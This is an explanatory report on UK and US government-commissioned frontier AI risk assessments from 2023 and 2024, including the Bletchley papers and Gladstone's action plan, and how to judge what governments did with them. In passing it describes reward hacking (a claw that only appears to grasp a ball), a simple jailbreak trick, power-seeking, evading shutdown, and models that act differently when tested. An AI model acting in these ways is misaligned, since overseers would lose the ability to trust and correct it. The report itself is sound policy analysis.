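# Government-commissioned risk assessments of frontier AI, 2023–2024, and what governments did with them

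## What did governments ask for, and how can uptake be judged?

A frontier AI risk assessment is a study of the harm that the most capable general-purpose AI models could do and, in some cases, of what a government should do about it. Between October 2022 and November 2023, the governments of the United Kingdom and the United States ordered or helped to order at least nine of them. Civil servants wrote some, and an advisory board, a contractor, research institutions and an international panel wrote the others. Two became widely known: the discussion paper that the British government published a week before its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the action plan that Gladstone AI, a four-person company, wrote for the US State Department.

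### Terms

The UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023), the discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". In October 2023 these were mainly the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. AlphaFold falls outside the definition because it does only one kind of task, predicting the shapes of proteins. Because the definition is relative to the most advanced current models, a model stops counting as frontier AI when better ones overtake it.

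Other definitions depend on how dangerous a model could be. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, defines frontier models as those that could have capabilities sufficient to severely threaten public safety. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) covered "dual-use foundation models", which have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping non-experts to make biological weapons or evading human control by deception. A very capable but harmless model would meet the British definition of frontier AI but neither of these two definitions.

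Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as the addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The UK government estimated that training compute had grown by a factor of 55 million in a decade. Regulators find the measure convenient because a developer can work it out before training starts, when there is no model to test.

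A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which some duty applies. Executive Order 14110 set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A company training a model above the relevant threshold had to tell the government its training plans, how it protected the finished model from theft, and the results of its red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second had to report those clusters too. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would reach the general threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, and the biological one in less than seventeen minutes. Real clusters run below their theoretical speed, so they take longer.

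Such a threshold requires developers to report but doesn't forbid any training. A company that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations must file reports under Biden's order. A licensing rule starting at 10^26 would require the company to get government permission before training or releasing the model, and a compute cap at 10^26 would make the training illegal. In *Defense in Depth*, the action plan for the State Department, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) proposed a new agency with licensing powers. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, they also wanted a cap, and suggested as an example a level just above the compute used to train GPT-4 and Gemini.

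In voluntary testing, a government evaluates a model only if the developer agrees. For example, President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a framework through which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order also states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises mandatory licensing.

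An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 2 (2023), is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs. Users can build on such a model freely, but they can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

### Why the requests came when they did

The earliest requests came from the arms control field. In October 2022 the State Department asked its International Security Advisory Board, a panel of independent experts, how AI and related technologies affect arms control, nonproliferation and verification, according to Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023). That month the department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation also invited bids for the report that became the action plan. The bureau already dealt with chemical, biological,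 radiological and nuclear risks, and TIME reported that it wanted help deciding whether to cover AI too.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who run Gladstone, had been briefing officials since 2021. By their account, many of the officials agreed that the risks were significant but said another team was responsible for dealing with them. The Harrises are describing their own sales effort, and the State Department did not comment. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so the alarm that followed cannot explain either request, though it may well have influenced the answers. Harris and colleagues say the plan took thirteen months to develop. It was delivered in February 2024, so nearly all of the work came after ChatGPT's release.

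The U.S. Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, enacted on 23 December 2022, required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of events that could set back or end human civilisation. Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024) wrote the assessment at the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which the research organisation RAND runs for the department. It covered six hazards, including AI and asteroid impacts.

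A year later, the British government instead needed a discussion paper that people could refer to at a summit. It had set out the summit's scope on 25 September 2023, according to the publication history of its *AI Safety Summit introduction* (2023). The summit's aims were to consider the risks of AI and to discuss how internationally coordinated action could reduce them. Ministers, company executives and campaigners would arrive with different ideas of what the risks were, and the government called a "shared understanding" of them essential on the discussion paper's page. The paper claimed only that it could start a conversation.

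President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened. The studies it ordered had deadlines, and most had to address a regulatory question. The order gave Homeland Security 180 days to assess how AI could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to recommend ways to regulate or oversee the models concerned. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to report on open-weight models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had the same time to write guidance on generative AI. The Pentagon had 120 days to contract with the National Academies, which advise the government on science, for a biosecurity study.

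At Bletchley, governments agreed to support an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as its chair.

### The studies

NTIA held a public consultation before publishing its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024). The report considered only marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add to what AI poses anyway, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The Homeland Security report came from the department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*. It drew on consultations with government experts, AI companies, academics and outside model evaluators, according to CDO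 Magazine's *DHS Report Highlights AI’s Ability to Amplify Biochemical and Nuclear Threats* (2024).

| Study | Ordered by | Written by | Date | Method | Recommendations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government's discussion paper and annexes | UK government, for the summit | Civil servants | 25 October 2023; one annex added April 2025 | Review of evidence, with comments from eight outside experts | No, apart from more research |
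| Report on AI and arms control | State Department | International Security Advisory Board | Public 16 November 2023 | Study by a panel of independent experts | Yes |
| Action plan by Harris and colleagues | State Department | Gladstone AI | 26 February 2024; public 11 March | Conversations with over 200 people | Yes |
| Report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Executive Order 14110 | Homeland Security | April 2024; public in June | Expert consultation | Yes |
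| Generative AI companion to NIST's risk framework | Executive Order 14110 | NIST | July 2024 | Guidance built on an existing framework | Yes, for organisations that develop or use AI |
| Open-weight report by NTIA | Executive Order 14110 | NTIA | 30 July 2024 | Public comments, marginal-risk analysis | Yes |
| Catastrophic risk assessment by Van Abel and colleagues | Congress | Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center | End of October 2024 | Summary of what is known about six hazards | Yes, general ones |
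| International scientific report | Governments at Bletchley | Panel under Yoshua Bengio | Interim May 2024; final January 2025 | Review of published research | No |
| Study of AI and biosecurity | Executive Order 14110, through the Pentagon | National Academies | March 2025 | Expert committee | Yes |

Set among the political events of the time, the main dates run as follows.

- October 2022: the State Department makes its two requests.
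- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 23 December 2022: the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act becomes law.
- 25 September 2023: the UK government publishes the scope of its summit.
- 25 October 2023: the discussion paper appears. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gives a speech on the summit the next day, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks* (2023) notes.
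- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- 1–2 November 2023: the summit meets at Bletchley Park.
- 26 February 2024: Gladstone delivers the action plan. On the same day the NTIA request for comments on open weights appears in the Federal Register.
- 11 March 2024: the action plan becomes public, a date that GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* confirms.
- 30 July 2024: NTIA publishes its report and advises the government to monitor open-weight models without restricting them.
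- End of October 2024: Homeland Security publishes the catastrophic risk assessment, two weeks before Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, reviewed it.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110, as a note in the U.S. Code records.

### Five outcomes for a proposal

A government can do five things with a proposal.

- Adopted: it does in substance what the study proposed, whatever name it gives the result.
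- Adopted in weaker form: it pursues the same purpose with less force or narrower scope, for instance by offering voluntary tests where the study asked for licences.
- Not adopted: no measure follows. A bill that a legislature never passes belongs here.
- Reversed: it puts the measure in place, and then it or a successor removes it. Policies that owe nothing to a study can go the same way: the 10^26 reporting rule lost its basis when Trump revoked Biden's order.
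- Revived: the measure comes back after a reversal or a period of neglect, perhaps from another administration and under another name.

These labels apply to individual proposals, since all five might be needed for a study with thirty proposals. A proposal's label can also change over time, so each label needs a date. Some proposals must be split into parts before anyone can judge them. For example, if a government created the agency that Harris and colleagues wanted but gave it no power to license, it would have adopted only half of the proposal. Harris and colleagues made uptake easier to judge in one respect by calling their recommendations "semi-flexible", meaning that in some cases an existing office could take on work they had assigned to a new one. In those cases, a government that gives the full task to an existing office has adopted the proposal.

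The British discussion paper fits the scheme badly. It calls for more research and proposes no rules, so there is little in it to adopt or reject. Others could still borrow a definition, a list of risks or a way of arguing from it.

### Three checks for influence

Uptake alone doesn't show that the study contributed to the decision. It helps to check whether the study came before the decision, whether its wording matches the policy's, and whether officials cite it.

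Comparing dates can rule out apparent cases of uptake. The summit's definition of frontier AI predates the discussion paper of 25 October 2023, which might seem to be its source. The UK government had first published the summit introduction containing the definition a month earlier, and acknowledged there that it was building on existing definitions. But a report's ideas can also reach a government before publication, because officials see drafts. The action plan's bibliography also lists an earlier Gladstone deliverable, a 2023 survey of AI technologies, so parts of Gladstone's thinking could have reached the State Department well before February 2024.

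Similar wording in a report and a later policy needs more careful interpretation, as an invented case shows. In March a consultant advises a transport ministry to open an office that tests self-driving lorries before they go on sale, and in September the ministry opens one. But the lorry makers had offered in January to submit to tests, a neighbouring country had opened its own office in February, and the minister had promised one at the last election. Suppose the chance of a testing office was 0.9 if the ministry followed the consultant and 0.8 if nobody there read the report. Someone who initially thought it 50 per cent likely that the consultant had influenced the ministry should raise that estimate only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 per cent, when the office opens.

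The evidence of influence is stronger if the consultant asked for a test period of 47 days and the ministry's rules contain the same odd figure. If such a match has a probability of 0.5 with influence and 0.01 without it, the same calculation gives a probability of influence of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.01), or about 98 per cent. A shared unusual number or coined phrase is therefore strong evidence of influence, while shared calls for "testing", "standards" and "international cooperation" are almost no evidence, because nearly everyone who wrote about AI policy in 2023 was asking for them.

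Citation by officials is the most direct evidence of influence, but also the easiest to inflate. In its response to a public consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government credited its own risk reports with having "laid the groundwork" for an international agreement on evaluating the science of AI safety, but it had an interest in saying so. Silence is ambiguous too. The State Department did not answer TIME's questions about the action plan, and officials may prefer not to name a study whose boldest proposals would embarrass them. If the dates fit, the wording is distinctive and officials cite the study, it is reasonable to say that the study influenced the policy, though the government might still have done the same without it. Influence is likely if the dates fit and the wording is distinctive but no official mentions the study, and there is no case for it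 if only the dates fit.

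## What did the UK papers of October 2023 say?

In its main discussion paper, the UK government argued that frontier AI was improving fast and would probably continue to, that nobody yet knew how to build or test it reliably, and that the possible harms were serious enough to call for more research. Two annexes came out with the paper, one on future risks and one on generative AI up to 2025. A third, on scenarios for 2030, followed in April 2025.

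### What the models could do

Companies such as OpenAI trained large language models in two phases. During pre-training, which used most of the compute, a model predicted the next word in millions or billions of documents and learned from its errors. During fine-tuning, the developer trained it further on smaller, carefully chosen datasets to make it better at certain tasks or to steer its behaviour. The resulting models could write working code, pass exams, translate between languages and summarise long documents. They also produced false statements that sounded confident, did badly at tasks with many steps, and performed worse on questions reworded so that they no longer resembled the training data. Researchers disagreed about how much the models reasoned and how much they relied on memorised text and rules of thumb.

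Some programmers had turned models into agents using a "scaffold", a program that prompts a model to write a plan and then carry it out step by step with tools such as a web browser. AutoGPT was the best-known example. These agents failed at most tasks and often got stuck in loops. But the UK government saw them as a warning about testing, because a better prompt, tool or scaffold can make a finished model more capable at a tiny fraction of the cost of pre-training it. Anyone with access to the model can make these improvements after release, so the developer's earlier tests may understate what it can do.

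### Why the government expected progress to continue

Progress came from compute, data and algorithms, and from enhancements that developers added after training. Each year, spending on compute roughly tripled, the price of compute fell by about 30 per cent, and better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result. Together, these changes had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 8.6 each year (3 ÷ 0.7 × 2). Training datasets grew by more than 50 per cent a year. The government thought a shortage of one input was unlikely to stop progress, since each could drive it without the others.

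Researchers had also discovered scaling laws, which predict how well a model will guess the next word based on the amount of compute and data used to train it. Average scores on broad tests also rose fairly predictably, but particular abilities did not. Some seemed to appear suddenly once models passed a certain size, although other researchers disputed this interpretation. A developer could therefore be fairly confident that its next model would be better without knowing what new abilities it would have.

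The government expected rapid progress for several years but doubted that the growth in compute and data could last beyond 2030 without new approaches, because a single training run would by then cost hundreds of billions of pounds. A footnote gives an estimate of $150 billion, which assumes that the reported $50 million cost of GPT-4 triples every year for seven years. Seven triplings actually give about $109 billion, but an eighth would take the cost past $300 billion, so the error hardly affects the argument. AI could also speed up its own development. Researchers were already using models to write code and produce training data, and more automation would leave governments less time to prepare.

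### The disagreement about human-level AI

In some surveys of machine learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2035 at more than 10 per cent. Forecasts based on computing costs and research spending sometimes gave a similar result. The UK government also reported the view of "many, if not most, other researchers", who did not expect AI to match humans generally within twenty years and did not share others' concern that it might.

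These positions overlap. A researcher who thinks the chance is 12 per cent by 2035 and 35 per cent by 2043 belongs to both groups. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) cites surveys from 2011 to 2022 in which the estimated date for a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI ranged from 2040 to 2068, which is consistent with this reading. Much of the dispute is then about how seriously a government should take a chance of one in ten, a question the main paper does not answer.

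The evidence was thin on both sides. The three surveys behind the 2035 figure had 406, 296 and 734 respondents, with response rates of 17 to 20 per cent. Researchers who expect dramatic progress may be more likely to respond to such surveys. Two of the survey teams checked for this bias and found no significant sign of it, but the government warned that they could have missed something they did not measure. To support the sceptical view, the government cited a survey of language-processing researchers and an article by Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of claims that human-level AI is imminent.

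The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote Annex A after consulting more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. The experts' estimates for when the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks, would arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. GO-Science noted that many of those who predicted AGI soon had a commercial interest in the technology, while independent experts generally could not inspect the models. It also thought the concept of AGI might be a distraction, since a model that outperforms humans at a few dangerous tasks is a risk even if it fails at many others.

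### Why the models were hard to make safe

Before discussing particular harms, the UK government described conditions that would make many of them worse. Developers cannot write down in code everything they want a model to do, so they train it to score well on a measure of human approval, which can reward the wrong behaviour. In one experiment, people trained an AI to grasp a ball by giving feedback on what they saw through a camera, and it learned to place its claw between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. Users could also often get round safeguards against harmful requests by simple means, such as telling the model to begin its answer with a yes.

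No one had a good way to check whether a model was safe. A developer specifies how a model learns, but cannot interpret the hundreds of billions of numbers that training produces. Researchers had explained only a small fraction of the behaviour of even toy models. The alternative was to give a model many inputs and examine its answers, but nobody can try every input, and the government found no established standards for such tests.

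A company that offers its model only through an interface can monitor users and cut off their access, but it cannot do either once they have the weights. Others can still copy some of a model's abilities through an interface. For example, researchers used answers from GPT-3.5 to train Alpaca, an openly released model without the same safety features.

The remaining conditions were economic. An AI developer, like a company that emits carbon, does not pay for all the harm it causes, and a developer that spends more on safety may fall behind its rivals. High training costs also favoured a few large companies. This part of the paper comes closest to a case for regulation, because economists usually recommend rules, taxes or liability to correct such market failures. The government did not go on to discuss a remedy.

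### Societal harms and misuse

The paper discusses false information, disruption at work and bias as harms to society at large. Cheap, realistic text and images could lead people to believe falsehoods and to distrust genuine evidence. Workers in IT, finance and law appeared the most exposed to automation, and those in manufacturing, farming and mining the least. But about 60 per cent of the job categories of the 2020s had not existed in 1940, so past losses were a poor guide to the total number of jobs. The government noted that removing race and gender from training data rarely prevents bias, because a model can infer them from names and other details. It treated biased decisions as a form of misalignment, in which a system behaves in ways its developers did not intend. The paper also discusses misalignment, far more speculatively, in relation to loss of control.

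The section on misuse covers weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. Models could already give laboratory instructions, help plan experiments and, when connected to laboratory robots, run some of them. But no study had compared people using a model with people using only web search, so nobody knew how much the model added. Models saved skilled cyberattackers time and wrote persuasive phishing messages, but their errors limited how much they helped beginners. Defenders could use models too, and the UK government left open which side would gain more. On disinformation, the section cites an experiment in which readers tried to tell articles by the larger GPT-3 models from human writing. They were right about 52 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing.

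### Loss of control

According to the UK government, humans could lose control of AI in two ways. First, they might hand over more and more decisions because AI is cheaper or more effective, until taking those decisions back becomes too costly or dangerous. This could happen without any developer intending it, and as with climate change, many people could see it happening and still be unable to stop it. Second, AI systems might actively work to increase their own influence.

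To actively reduce human control, a system needs both a disposition to do so and the capability to succeed against people's countermeasures. The disposition could come from a malicious person's instructions. It could also come from an unintended goal, since more influence would help a system achieve many different goals. Researchers had seen AI pursue unintended goals in laboratory experiments, though that is a long way from a system that seeks power in the world.

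The government collected what it called early signs of capability. In an online study, about 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a language model that favoured one view, and afterwards they agreed with that view considerably more often. Models could keep up coherent lies in simple games. No system could survive and copy itself across the internet unaided, but agents could do some of the necessary tasks. The government concluded that these abilities were too weak to pose a significant risk at the time.

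A system that met both conditions would cause a catastrophe only if it also controlled something with large effects, such as military or financial systems, either because people had put it in charge or because it had taken over. The gradual handover of decisions would give a system that control, so the two routes to losing control reinforce each other. Because the conditions are not independent, nobody can estimate the danger by guessing a probability for each and multiplying them.

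Annex A also covers existential risk. The UK government found "insufficient evidence to rule out" such a threat from future frontier AI, while many experts considered it very unlikely. This is a weak finding that would also apply to many technologies that do not exist yet. The annex is more useful where it lists the abilities that would raise the risk, including autonomy, self-improvement, evading shutdown and behaving differently during a test. At the time, there were no agreed ways to measure these abilities.

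### The annex on generative AI to 2025

Of the October 2023 papers, only the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* draws on intelligence assessments, along with research, expert opinion and open sources. It leaves out military uses. Officials expected that over the next 18 months or so, generative AI would amplify existing risks more than create new ones. They ranked digital risks such as hacking, fraud and child sexual abuse images highest, and expected the risks to politics and public trust to become as serious as more people used the technology. They also expected terrorists' need for physical supplies to remain an obstacle to sophisticated attacks.

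The annex expresses its judgements on a "probability yardstick", which ties each phrase to a range of percentages. Some of the judgements were these:

| Phrase | Probability | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Open-source models will be more capable than the leading commercial models by 2025 |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Generative AI will fully automate computer hacking by 2025 |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Generative AI will speed up some related technologies, such as quantum computing |
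| Likely | 55–75% | Activists and lone actors will use it for political, ideological or personal ends |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Criminals will adopt it as fast as the general population |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Less sophisticated attackers will manage attacks that were previously beyond them |

The yardstick makes the annex easier to check afterwards than the main paper, which gives few numbers and describes "some experts" disagreeing with "others". Without the yardstick, a reader may be reassured that full automation of hacking is "unlikely", a term that here means a chance of about one in three or four.

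Annex B gives no references for its judgements, so readers outside government cannot check the reasoning or tell which judgements come from intelligence and which from newspapers. This also affects the main paper, which cites only Annex B for its most confident statement on misuse, that frontier AI will "almost certainly" keep lowering the barriers for less sophisticated attackers.

### Five scenarios for 2030

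GO-Science approached the longer term through scenarios, which are stories about how the future might turn out. It first listed 27 things that were both important and uncertain, then grouped them into five "critical uncertainties": how capable AI becomes, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the annex that the government published in April 2025, explains the rest of the procedure. Each uncertainty received two extreme outcomes, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations. The team compared the outcomes with one another and discarded combinations that seemed incoherent or especially implausible. That left 13, from which experts helped to choose five by vote. GO-Science then scored the chosen scenarios from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

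| Uncertainty | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How capable AI is | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| How open access is | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| How safe AI is | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| How widely people use it | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| How far countries cooperate | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In Unpredictable Advanced AI, open-source developers of the late 2020s combine several systems into highly autonomous agents that need less compute than the large companies' models. Some agents seize data and computing power to reach their goals. Attacks on infrastructure increase, and in 2030 intelligence services learn that terrorists are using AI tools to try to make biological weapons. Scientists also make a series of rapid discoveries.

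In the scenario "AI Disrupts the Workforce", large companies sell narrow systems that do what their operators expect, and no such accidents occur. Employers in fields such as accounting and transport use these systems to replace staff. Unemployment and poverty lead to a public backlash.

In the "Wild West" scenario, large companies, start-ups and authoritarian states build many moderately capable systems. Criminals clone voices and faces, fraud and the theft of trade secrets become common, and the authorities cannot keep up with the number of different systems in use.

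In the scenario "On the Knife's Edge", a large company launches a system it calls AGI. The system passes the agreed checks, but evaluators suspect it recognises when they are testing it, and some researchers fear it could improve its own code. Most people are content, because AI has helped with major health problems and some employers have shortened the working week.

In the "AI Disappoints" scenario, models still make factual errors and need close supervision. Investors move on to fusion energy and quantum computing. Safety researchers use the slower pace to make several breakthroughs, but productivity stagnates.

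GO-Science deliberately made all five scenarios uncomfortable. It assumed no new action by the British government, so that officials could test policies against each one, and it left out any largely benign future because most of the experts it consulted thought a good outcome would require intervention. The need for intervention is therefore an assumption of the exercise, and the scenarios are not evidence for it.

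There is a second bias in the scores. Both scenarios with open access score 1 or 2 for safety, and all three with controlled access score 4 or 5, although evaluators in the Knife's Edge scenario have doubts. The set does not include scenarios in which open models are safe or closed models score badly, which may have been dropped as implausible or lost the vote. Without them, an official who tests a policy on open-weight models against these five scenarios will always find that openness is dangerous.

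Short versions of the stories appeared in Annex A in October 2023. The report of April 2025 added the scores, the method and the results of a small public consultation, in which participants ranked safety above capability and found the risks easier to picture than the benefits. GO-Science also named three areas where action would help in any scenario: reducing bias, teaching people to use AI, and building international cooperation. It did not settle harder questions, including whether the benefits of open models justify the risks and whether slower development would be worth the delay in benefits. It admitted that experts had developed and reviewed the scenarios quickly, in time for the summit, and might have missed evidence.

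Departments used the scenarios widely enough that GO-Science wrote new ones to replace them. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which it wrote with the AI Security Institute and the technology department, adds job losses as a sixth uncertainty and sets out five new scenarios. They range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and AI outperforms humans at only a minority of cognitive tasks, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at nearly all of them and misaligned systems pose severe risks.

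### What the papers asked for, and what their methods can establish

The main paper calls for more research, a shared understanding of the risks and international cooperation, but not for licences, compute thresholds or other rules. Annex A comes closest to listing rules. In it, the UK government wrote that measures against the gravest risks "could include" compulsory reports on the training of large models and compulsory safety assessments, but also that the annex does not set out policy responses.

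The request for research suited the evidence. The UK government wrote that the risks needed more study regardless of how likely they were, which is reasonable because research is useful whether a danger turns out to be large or small. A licensing rule is harder to justify that way. It imposes costs from the first day, so a government needs at least a rough idea of how likely the harm is and how much of it the rule would prevent. Annex B gives probabilities for several kinds of misuse up to 2025, but none of the papers gives a probability of losing control of AI or estimates how much harm a rule would prevent.

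A literature review can establish what researchers have published, where they disagree and which claims nobody has tested properly. The discussion of biological weapons does this well when it points out that a comparison with web search is missing. Only an experiment could provide that comparison, and the main paper reports none by the government. A review also shares the weaknesses of its sources. Many of the references in Annex A had not been peer reviewed, and developers had carried out the most extensive evaluations of their own models. In the main paper, six footnotes on biology and chemistry cite a then-forthcoming report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security think tank. The government also said that it had concentrated on evidence for risks, so the number of studies on each side of a question does not show where the balance of evidence lay.

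Scenarios can expose a weakness in a policy before anyone adopts it. For example, a rule with a compute threshold works as intended in the "Knife's Edge" scenario, where one large company uses a vast amount of compute to train the dangerous system. The same rule could miss the danger entirely in the "Unpredictable Advanced AI" scenario, where open-source developers create the agents by combining smaller systems. A compute threshold may therefore not be enough by itself. To decide whether it is still worth having, an official would need to know which of the two futures is more likely, and GO-Science put that question outside the scope of its 2026 report.

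## What did the State Department's contractor recommend?

Harris and colleagues recommended that the United States regulate frontier AI in stages, first through emergency rules from the President, then through a licensing agency created by Congress, and finally through a treaty. They wanted a legal limit on the compute anyone could use to train a model, and they urged the authorities to consider making it a crime to publish the weights of powerful models. They argued that a government needs a wide margin of safety when the worst outcome is extreme and irreversible and nobody knows how likely it is. The UK government, faced with much the same dangers, had asked only for more research.

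### The diagnosis

The plan deals with two kinds of catastrophic risk, a term Harris and colleagues use for anything up to human extinction. Edouard Harris later recalled meeting strong resistance behind the scenes to printing the word "extinction", and even "AGI" (Harris, 2025).

Weaponisation is the use of AI to do harm. TIME, which obtained the plan's full text, quoted a warning that AI systems could "design and even execute catastrophic biological, chemical, or cyber attacks". VentureBeat's examples from the plan include disinformation campaigns and the automatic discovery of zero-day vulnerabilities, software flaws that nobody has yet fixed. No AI system could fully carry out such attacks at the time, though there were early signs of progress.

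On loss of control, Harris and colleagues argued, like the UK papers, that a system with an unintended goal may seek power because power helps with most goals. They stressed that a misaligned system becomes more dangerous as it becomes more competent, even if it has no hostile aim, because a very capable system finds effective ways to reach its goal, including ways its developers never thought of.

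This argument mainly concerns AGI, which Harris and colleagues define as a system that outperforms humans in all economically and strategically relevant domains. This is a stricter standard than matching humans at most cognitive tasks. They wrote that all the frontier laboratories had said they intended or expected to reach AGI by the end of the decade.

Competition makes both risks worse. If the first company to build AGI will earn most of the profits, each laboratory has much more reason to spend on larger models than on safety or security. Poor security then makes it easier for a foreign government to steal a model and turn it into a weapon. A rule that binds every laboratory would let each one slow down without falling behind the others, which is why, as Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media, important groups inside the laboratories would welcome safeguards from the government.

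### What the interviews can show

The team consulted more than 200 people from the American, British and Canadian governments, cloud providers, AI safety organisations and the frontier laboratories. Jeremie Harris said the team deliberately included sceptics and people who worked on making models more capable. The team also held workshops where American experts on weapons of mass destruction looked for weaknesses in the analysis and recommendations.

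One laboratory employee, speaking anonymously, described a "lax approach to safety" at their laboratory, according to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*. Another thought their laboratory could not contain the AGI it expected to build soon. Many technical staff privately judged that their employers' security could not withstand a sustained theft attempt by a sophisticated attacker.

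Interviews like these are good evidence that at least one laboratory has a problem. A security engineer knows whether a laboratory encrypts its weights and who can copy them, so a single honest account can show that the laboratory is careless. But the plan does not name the people interviewed or their employers, so outsiders cannot check the accounts and the laboratories cannot respond to them.

Interviews are much weaker evidence of how common a problem is. If 5 per cent of a laboratory's 1,000 staff think their employer is reckless, an interviewer whom worried people seek out could speak to all fifty and hear the same story every time. This kind of selection may have happened here, since Jeremie Harris told TIME that the project had served as a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their organisations were on course to avoid catastrophe. He and his brother Edouard had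 also been worried since GPT-3 came out in 2020, and had left their own AI company to study the risks. Edouard said they began the project with some scepticism about regulation, but they could already have made up their minds about the danger.

The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz shared most of Gladstone's concerns, but argued in *On the Gladstone Report* (Zvi, 2024) that the findings gave an informed sceptic no reason to change position. Such a sceptic could assume that the quotations came from the most worried of the 200 interviewees. Mowshowitz wanted statistics, such as the share of staff who thought their laboratory was unprepared. The criticism is fair, and a short questionnaire given to everyone the team met would have partly answered it.

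In December 2023 the team asked some frontier researchers how likely the world was to end up, during 2024, on a path to a catastrophic AI outcome. Their answers ranged from 4 to 20 per cent (Krietzberg, *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*). Edouard Harris later said that he had asked only five to ten people and that the 20 per cent was something of an outlier, but that those working on the most advanced systems gave higher numbers.

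The poll was small and informal, so it is weak evidence of what researchers in general believed. The range of answers is also wider than it looks. If the risk stayed constant, 4 per cent a year would add up to about 34 per cent over ten years, and 20 per cent a year to about 89 per cent. The question was also vague. The world could have entered a path to catastrophe in 2024 without anything terrible happening that year, so the events of 2024 could not easily prove the respondents wrong.

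Harris and colleagues acknowledged some of these limits. Krietzberg quotes them as saying that there is "no direct empirical evidence that a future AGI system will behave dangerously", and they added that there is none that it will behave safely either. They relied on theoretical arguments and experiments with weaker systems. They also accepted that companies predicting AGI within a few years might have reasons to exaggerate. Krietzberg objected that they claimed to have evidence for uncontrollable AI without exploring it, and that they neglected the harm AI was already doing.

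The case for the plan therefore depends more on the argument about safety margins than on the interviews. Readers who accept that argument need only a modest probability of disaster to support strong measures, but others will probably want better evidence than anonymous testimony.

### The five lines of effort

The title *Defense in Depth* refers to using several overlapping controls so that the failure of one does not lead to disaster. Harris and colleagues grouped their recommended controls into five "lines of effort".

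The first would stabilise the situation over one to three years. The executive branch would act without waiting for Congress, because AI was advancing so fast that an ordinary policy process might finish too late. An AI Observatory would monitor the field and share information about threats. Developers would have to follow interim safety and security rules, overseen by an interagency AI Safety Task Force. Harris and colleagues suggested the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the President powers over industry, as one possible legal basis, but conceded that it might not apply. As a fallback, they proposed asking companies to comply voluntarily.

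This line also includes controls on the AI supply chain, especially advanced chips. Software is easy to copy, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make. According to TIME, Harris and colleagues thought regulating the spread of this hardware might be the most important long-term safeguard. They wanted the government to explore licensing exports only of chips with built-in technology that shows whether they are being used for a large training run. They also warned that excessive controls could help foreign chip makers grow and so reduce American influence over the supply chain.

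The second line would prepare the government for emergencies through interagency working groups, training for officials, a list of warning signs that an AI incident may be coming, and contingency plans based on scenarios. The contingency plans would also show how many months' notice the government needs before a dangerous model spreads, and regulators would use that figure to decide which training runs need a licence.

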